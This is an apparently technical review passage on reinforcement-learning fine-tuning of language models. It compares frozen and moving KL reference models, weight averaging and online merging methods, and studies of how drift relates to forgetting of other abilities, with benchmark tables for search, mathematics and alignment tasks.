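|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 6.0 | 11.4 | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| TriviaQA | 12.2 | 19.7 | 58.3 | 62.4 |
| PopQA | 7.6 | 11.6 | 41.3 | 44.5 |
| HotpotQA | 4.7 | 10.3 | 29.7 | 34.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 5.1 | 14.0 | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| MuSiQue | 0.9 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| Bamboogle | 4.8 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 19.4 |
| Average | 5.9 | 10.6 | 31.2 | 34.8 |

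The moving reference scored higher on all seven tests, by 3.6 points on average. The largest gain was on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, but the average gain is still about 3 points without it. On 2WikiMultiHopQA the two runs were practically tied.

Adding top-k KL raised the average much further, to as high as 42.5 percent with the extra entropy-like term. Without that term, top-k KL in the usual direction, from policy to reference, reached 36.4 percent.

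| Training | Average score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, frozen reference | 31.2 | – |
| EMA reference | 34.8 | 3.6 |
| EMA reference and top-k KL, without the extra term | 36.4 | 1.6 |
| EMA reference and top-k KL, with the extra term | 42.5 | 6.1 |

The moving reference alone therefore accounts for about a third of the full 11.3-point gain. More than half comes from a term unrelated to the reference. The middle step, which adds 1.6 points, changes two things, because GRPO's usual sampled estimate has the gradient of the KL in the opposite direction, from reference to policy.

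The order in which the components were added could affect these shares. A run with a frozen reference and the same top-k penalty and extra term would show how much of the 42.5 percent depends on a moving reference. If that run scored close to 42.5 percent, EMA-PG's results would mostly be evidence for keeping the policy varied, rather than for moving the reference.

Zhang and Ba's abstract on the website of the machine learning conference ICML 2026 still lists the average improvement of 33.3 percent from the first version of the paper. This is a relative improvement, from 31.2 to 41.6 percent. The current score of 42.5 percent is a relative improvement of 36 percent. With the EMA reference alone, the relative improvement is about 12 percent.

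The penalty strength also makes the 3.6 points harder to interpret. The runs used $\beta=0.001$, and as in earlier comparisons at a single $\beta$, a frozen reference with a smaller $\beta$ might have gained part of them. Zhang and Ba found that they needed a small positive $\beta$ to prevent collapse when they trained all of the model's weights, whereas some recipes omit the penalty altogether.

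### Is the comparison with WARP fair?

WARP averaged 10.6 percent, much closer to the untrained model's 5.9 than to GRPO's 31.2. Zhang and Ba take this as confirmation that sequence-level KL is unsuitable for agent tasks. Their own run with an EMA reference and token-level KL reached 34.8, so the averaged reference did not cause WARP's low score.

But the two runs differ in more than the level of the KL. WARP as published uses REINFORCE instead of GRPO, merges separately trained policies, and then moves the merged weights part of the way back towards the initial weights. The EMA-PG paper gives no settings for its WARP run, such as $\beta$, the number of policies, or how far the weights were moved back. With WARP's standard setting for that last step, the released model would keep only 30 percent of the change in weights. That is reasonable for a chatbot whose reward rises early and then levels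 off, but a base model that has to learn to use a search engine may not be able to use one at all with so little of the change.

The penalty strength also matters. WARP's standard $\beta$ of 0.1 was for scores from a reward model. In the earlier noise example, the sum of log ratios had a standard deviation of 3.2, which becomes 0.32 when multiplied by 0.1. If a correct answer earns 1 and 5.9 percent of answers are correct, the reward has a standard deviation of only 0.24, so the penalty would add more variation to the training signal than the reward does. At $\beta=0.001$, the variation from the penalty would be negligible.

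With a reward of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the exact solution to the objective multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. This leaves ample room for a high score, so the penalty's effect on the exact solution does not explain the failure. Noise, slow training and the return stage are more likely causes, but only noise supports the argument against sequence-level KL.

A direct test of that argument would be to take the run that scored 34.8, switch only its KL from tokens to whole answers, and retune $\beta$. The existing comparison shows that a version of WARP transferred badly to search. It is weak evidence about WARP in preference training, where the answers are shorter, the rewards less reliable, and the starting model already competent.

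### Results in mathematics

The mathematics experiment gives clearer evidence that the moving reference helps, because the reported gain does not depend on top-k KL. Zhang and Ba started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the same model as in ProRL, and trained it on about 40,000 problems with known answers. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, frozen reference | GRPO, EMA reference |
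|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.3 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| AMC | 49.9 | 65.6 | 68.6 |
| Minerva | 25.6 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.6 | 40.0 | 44.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 27.7 | 29.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.6 | 50.8 | 53.9 |
| Average | 43.0 | 50.3 | 52.8 |

The EMA run averaged 52.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent without EMA, and scored higher on all six tests. Its gain over the starting model was 9.8 points instead of 7.3. The differences on individual tests are small. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, a lead of 4.6 points means fewer than two more problems solved per attempt. The consistent lead across tests is stronger evidence than any single score, although all six test the same trained skill.

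Pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, also rose on the five tests for which the paper plots it. Reinforcement learning often improves the first attempt while making all the attempts alike, so pass@16 can stagnate or fall. Zhang and Ba suggest that the moving reference reduces this loss of variety.

The policy with the looser tie to the starting model solved more problems across 16 attempts, even though a looser tie would be expected to let it concentrate on fewer answers. It may have learned methods that the frozen-reference policy never acquired, which would raise pass@16 even if its answers were less varied. Measuring variety directly, such as by counting the distinct correct methods per problem, would help to distinguish this explanation from an increase in variety.

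### No test outside the trained skills

The paper and its appendices don't test abilities outside the training target. Zhang and Ba tested the search model on questions that call for search and the mathematics model on mathematics. Results on the five unseen search datasets show that the search skill transfers to new questions, but they don't measure whether the model still follows instructions, writes code or translates as well as before. Pass@16 is closer to a retention test because it can reveal whether the model has lost methods it once had, but it covers only mathematics.

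The mathematics model would be better for such a test because it had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The run would also need to be much longer than the reference's lag. Over a few hundred steps at $\eta=0.99$, good retention could result from a reference that had hardly moved from the starting model.

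## Independent comparisons of retained ability

Researchers proposing other methods have tested a wider range of abilities than most of those who developed moving-reference methods, and have used moving averages and KL penalties of several strengths as baselines. Other researchers have studied whether drift predicts forgetting, which matters for any method that allows more drift.

### Averaging the weights before and after training

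*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* starts from OpenLLaMA-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on conversations. The researchers then trained it on HH by rejection sampling. In each of ten iterations, the current model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model was trained on those answers.

Seven tests measured abilities outside this target: four of common sense (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, RACE and PIQA), two of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), and one of French-to-English translation. As the reward rose, reading and translation scores kept falling, while common sense scores improved at first and declined later.

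The researchers compared early stopping, two penalties on changes to the weights, small trainable adapters, a penalty on changes to the output probabilities, a moving average, and plain averaging. Plain averaging happens once, after training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

Varying $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 traces a curve of reward against retained ability. This curve was better than those of nearly all the other methods. The paper shows the comparison only in graphs, so it gives no exact margin.

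The paper's only table of results covers a refinement that divides the model's layers into three blocks, each with its own $\alpha$. The researchers applied it to two public 7-billion-parameter models that other developers had trained with DPO.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| After averaging by block | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
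| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| After averaging by block | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

All eight scores rose, most by about a point or less. The table omits the models' scores before DPO, so it doesn't show how much of the lost ability was recovered by averaging.

The recommended setting, $\alpha=0.2$, is puzzling because under the formula the merged model keeps only a fifth of the change from preference training, yet the researchers report no loss of alignment. If their experiments instead used $\alpha$ for the starting model's share, the merged model would keep four-fifths of the change, and the result would be much less surprising. Anyone copying the setting should check which convention the code follows.

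Averaging also did much better than the KL penalty in PPO, which the researchers tried at $\beta=0.05$, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger penalties reduced forgetting only partly. Below 0.05, the policy collapsed before reaching its best reward. The researchers then restarted from a policy saved three iterations before the collapse and reinitialized the critic, the network that predicts rewards. The reward climbed much higher before training failed again. ProRL's second run recovered in a similar way, but the researchers describe no change of reference model in the PPO experiment, so returning to earlier weights and clearing part of the training state can evidently help without that change.

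Mixing pretraining text into training worked better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. This is consistent with the InstructGPT results, where the same method restored most of the lost performance on SQuAD and DROP. Both of those test reading comprehension, so they may have made the method look more general than it is.

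### The moving-average baseline

The paper calls its moving-average baseline "stochastic moving averaging" and cites the Elastic Reset paper for it. It says implementation details are in an appendix, but the appendix describes only the other methods. Neither the main text nor the appendix mentions copying the average into the policy or resetting the average to the starting model.

The baseline therefore seems to use only the averaging part of Elastic Reset. Without resets, the average doesn't affect training and behaves much like a slightly earlier checkpoint, so it should perform about as well as early stopping.

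The training data also differed. To test remedies for forgetting, the researchers fine-tuned the starting model on the best answers from an ordinary run. Elastic Reset, however, was designed for a policy that keeps writing new answers and can relearn from their rewards after each reset. The baseline's poor result is evidence against releasing a moving average in place of a plain one, but it provides little evidence about the full method.

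### Merging at every training step

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, build the merge into the optimizer. If $\Delta_t$ is the change that Adam would make at step $t$ and $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model, their OnDARE version updates the policy by

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta_t)+\alpha\,F(\theta_0-\theta_{\text{pre}})$$

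$F$ keeps a random fraction of the entries and sets the rest to zero. The last term pushes the policy further in the direction that supervised fine-tuning took. This push doesn't grow as the policy drifts, unlike the effect of a reset or a KL penalty.

One comparison covers three models trained on UltraFeedback with DPO and tested on 12 benchmarks in seven categories: mathematics, programming, instruction following, reading comprehension, knowledge, function calling, and keeping to one language. The table gives the average over the seven categories, followed by the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2.

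| Training | Qwen1.5 1.8B | Qwen1.5 7B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 41.8 / 4.0 | 57.3 / 10.7 | 57.7 / 22.9 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 41.8 / 4.8 | 58.4 / 11.7 | 58.0 / 24.1 |
| DPO, tuned $\beta$ | 42.2 / 4.8 | 58.5 / 11.7 | 59.0 / 23.1 |
| DPO with EMA | 41.8 / 4.7 | 58.2 / 12.9 | 58.3 / 24.4 |
| Plain averaging after DPO | 42.0 / 3.8 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 56.8 / 24.1 |
| OnDARE | 42.3 / 4.8 | 59.5 / 11.9 | 59.3 / 24.9 |

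Ordinary DPO did not lower the average score of any of the three models, though scores fell in some categories. Function calling on the smallest model, for example, dropped from 70.8 to 67.5. Plain averaging may have done so much worse here than on OpenLLaMA because there was little lost ability to restore. It also removed most or all of both Qwen models' gain on AlpacaEval.

The EMA baseline changed the benchmark average by between $-0.2$ and $+0.3$ points compared with ordinary DPO. On two tests graded by GPT-4, it raised Qwen 7B's AlpacaEval score by 1.24 but lowered its MT-Bench score by 0.32. Both changes are more than twice the standard deviation that Lu and colleagues report for GPT-4's scores.

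The description of this baseline also cites Elastic Reset but again mentions neither resets nor a moving reference. The only details given are that the average was updated at every step and that the best coefficient was 0.001. If that is the policy's weight in each update, the starting model still makes up 62 percent of the average after a 480-step pass through the data. Such an average should behave much like plain averaging, but the two differ by almost 3 points on AlpacaEval with Qwen 7B, so the baseline may have worked in some other way.

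Tuning $\beta$ raised the benchmark average by 0.4, 0.1 and 1.0 points. The 1.0-point gain was on Llama 3, and 0.8 points of it came from 14 more correct answers on the test of whether a model keeps to one language, which has only 244 prompts but counts for a seventh of the average. On the same model, 16 more correct answers on that test account for about 0.9 of OnDARE's 1.3-point gain.

In a separate experiment on Qwen 7B, Lu and colleagues loosened the constraint in ordinary DPO by lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.001. The model lost general ability as $\beta$ fell, and its MT-Bench score dropped to 6.25, below the 6.97 it had before preference training. In the idealized algebra for repeated rounds, a hundred complete hard updates at $\beta=0.1$ would loosen the constraint by the same amount. This equivalence is inexact for DPO, but the result gives reason not to assume that extra drift is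 harmless.

They also varied the merge interval from 5 to 200 steps. Longer intervals sharply lowered the MT-Bench score towards that of ordinary DPO, while the benchmark average fell less. Because the algorithm applies the same $\alpha$ at every merge, longer intervals also mean less merging in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

### Does drift predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that a model's distance from its starting model determines how much it forgets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They used six benchmarks to measure the loss of other abilities, including knowledge, common sense, programming and instruction following. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning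 forgot much less.

To look for the cause, they built a toy task on which they could run training to completion hundreds of times. A small network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. It then trained only on the digits, and any later errors on clothing counted as forgetting. Any even label was correct for an even digit, so many policies were equally correct.

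In this task, a quadratic function of the KL divergence, measured only on the digits, explained almost all the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$). Lambert's lecture gives this $R^2$, as does the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which doesn't mention the toy task. The fit was weaker for the language models ($R^2=0.71$), and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to noise in estimating KL and accuracy.

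Their KL runs in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, since it averages over the starting model's answers, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi_\theta)$. The toy task allowed them to compare it with other predictors:

| Predictor | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL averaged over the starting model's answers | 0.96 |
| KL averaged over the policy's answers | 0.93 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
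| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

The moving-reference papers' measure of drift is therefore nearly as good a predictor, at least in the toy task. Distance in weights is a poor predictor, which matters for Elastic Reset and WARP because they pull the policy back in weight space.

An experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues supports a causal role for KL divergence in forgetting. They worked out which correct labels would keep the toy network closest to its starting distribution, and used them for supervised training. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so its forgetting depended more on the outputs it learned than on the training algorithm.

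They also tested why reinforcement learning stays closer to the starting model. Training only on the policy's own correct answers gave a similar trade-off to GRPO, which also learns from wrong ones. SimPO, which trained on correct and incorrect answers written in advance, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Trust-region DPO and sDPO also train on fixed answers, so they may drift further for the same gain than a method that samples from the policy.

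Others had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. In a side result, Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to rounding in bfloat16, since training in 32-bit numbers gave the same performance without the sparse changes. This makes it more plausible that rounding froze some of the averaged references under slow soft updates.

The study is limited as evidence about preference training because its rewards measured correctness and its reinforcement learning runs on language models had no KL penalty. The researchers don't know what mechanism makes drift on one task damage another, or whether the relation holds for frontier models.

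### Objections to the KL account

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that models forget less with reinforcement learning, but the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. They tested retention on the two tasks left out of training, the MATH benchmark, and two sets of safety prompts.

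Supervised fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's instruction-following score by 25.2 points but lowered its score on the other tests by 27.8 points. GRPO raised the instruction-following score by 18.4 points and lowered the other score by 3.4. These losses are averages, so they don't show separately whether the models became less safe.

The most relevant experiment compared GRPO with and without a KL penalty ($\beta=0.05$). Gains and losses in ability were similar, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Chen and colleagues attribute the protection against forgetting to training on the policy's own answers. Supervised training also caused little forgetting when the model generated new answers at the start of each epoch, but caused a lot when all the answers came from the starting model.

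In a simple illustration, a probability curve has one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. Training on the model's own samples can shift the new peak and leave the old one almost intact, while training on outside samples pulls probability away from the old peak. When the curve has only one peak, training on the model's own samples causes slightly more forgetting than training on outside samples. The protection of old knowledge thus depends on the model already keeping the two kinds of behaviour separate.

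In earlier preference training, sampling new answers from the current model did not always preserve its other abilities. InstructGPT's PPO training did this and included a KL penalty, but the model's SQuAD score still fell by 14 points. The ten iterations on OpenLLaMA also used new answers each time, and reading and translation performance still declined. Both runs optimized a learned reward model, while Chen and colleagues rewarded correct answers. The models and the amount of training also differed, so the type of reward is only one possible explanation for the different results.

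### What follows for a moving reference

If forgetting rises with drift, methods that permit more drift should forget more, unless they cause less forgetting for the same amount of drift. The idealized algebra gives no reason to expect this advantage from hard updates. Among all policies with a given mean reward, the one with the least drift is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(\lambda r)$ for some number $\lambda$. A frozen reference and complete hard updates both lead to policies of this form, so at equal reward both have drifted equally far.

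How much further the policy can drift with a moving reference depends on the reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, any other answer earns 0, and the starting model is right a quarter of the time. With exact hard updates, drift approaches $\ln 4\approx 1.4$ nats but never exceeds it. With a reward model that gives every answer a different score, the limit is usually far higher, because the updates concentrate on a single answer.

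Updating the reference model should therefore cause less loss of existing abilities in mathematics training than in preference training. DeepSeek-R1's first reinforcement learning stage fits this, since scores fell on only one of the eight tests despite regular updates. But real training can depart from the ideal path. If entropy collapse leaves the policy with only one of thousands of correct answers, it drifts much further for the same reward.

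The path training takes could still reduce forgetting. In the toy task of Shenfeld and colleagues, steps that changed KL more also tended to point more in the direction that worsened the forgotten task. A slowly averaged reference restrains fast movement, so it might suppress the most harmful steps even though total drift keeps growing. This would fit trust-region DPO's nearly unchanged MixEval average, but MixEval might also be too coarse to detect the damage.

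None of these four studies compares frozen and moving references. Chen and colleagues come closest by removing the penalty. A moving reference usually constrains the policy less than a frozen one and more than no reference, so their result suggests that the update schedule makes little difference to retention in short runs with exact rewards. Preference training needs a separate test that tries several values of $\beta$ for each schedule and compares retention at equal reward and at equal drift.
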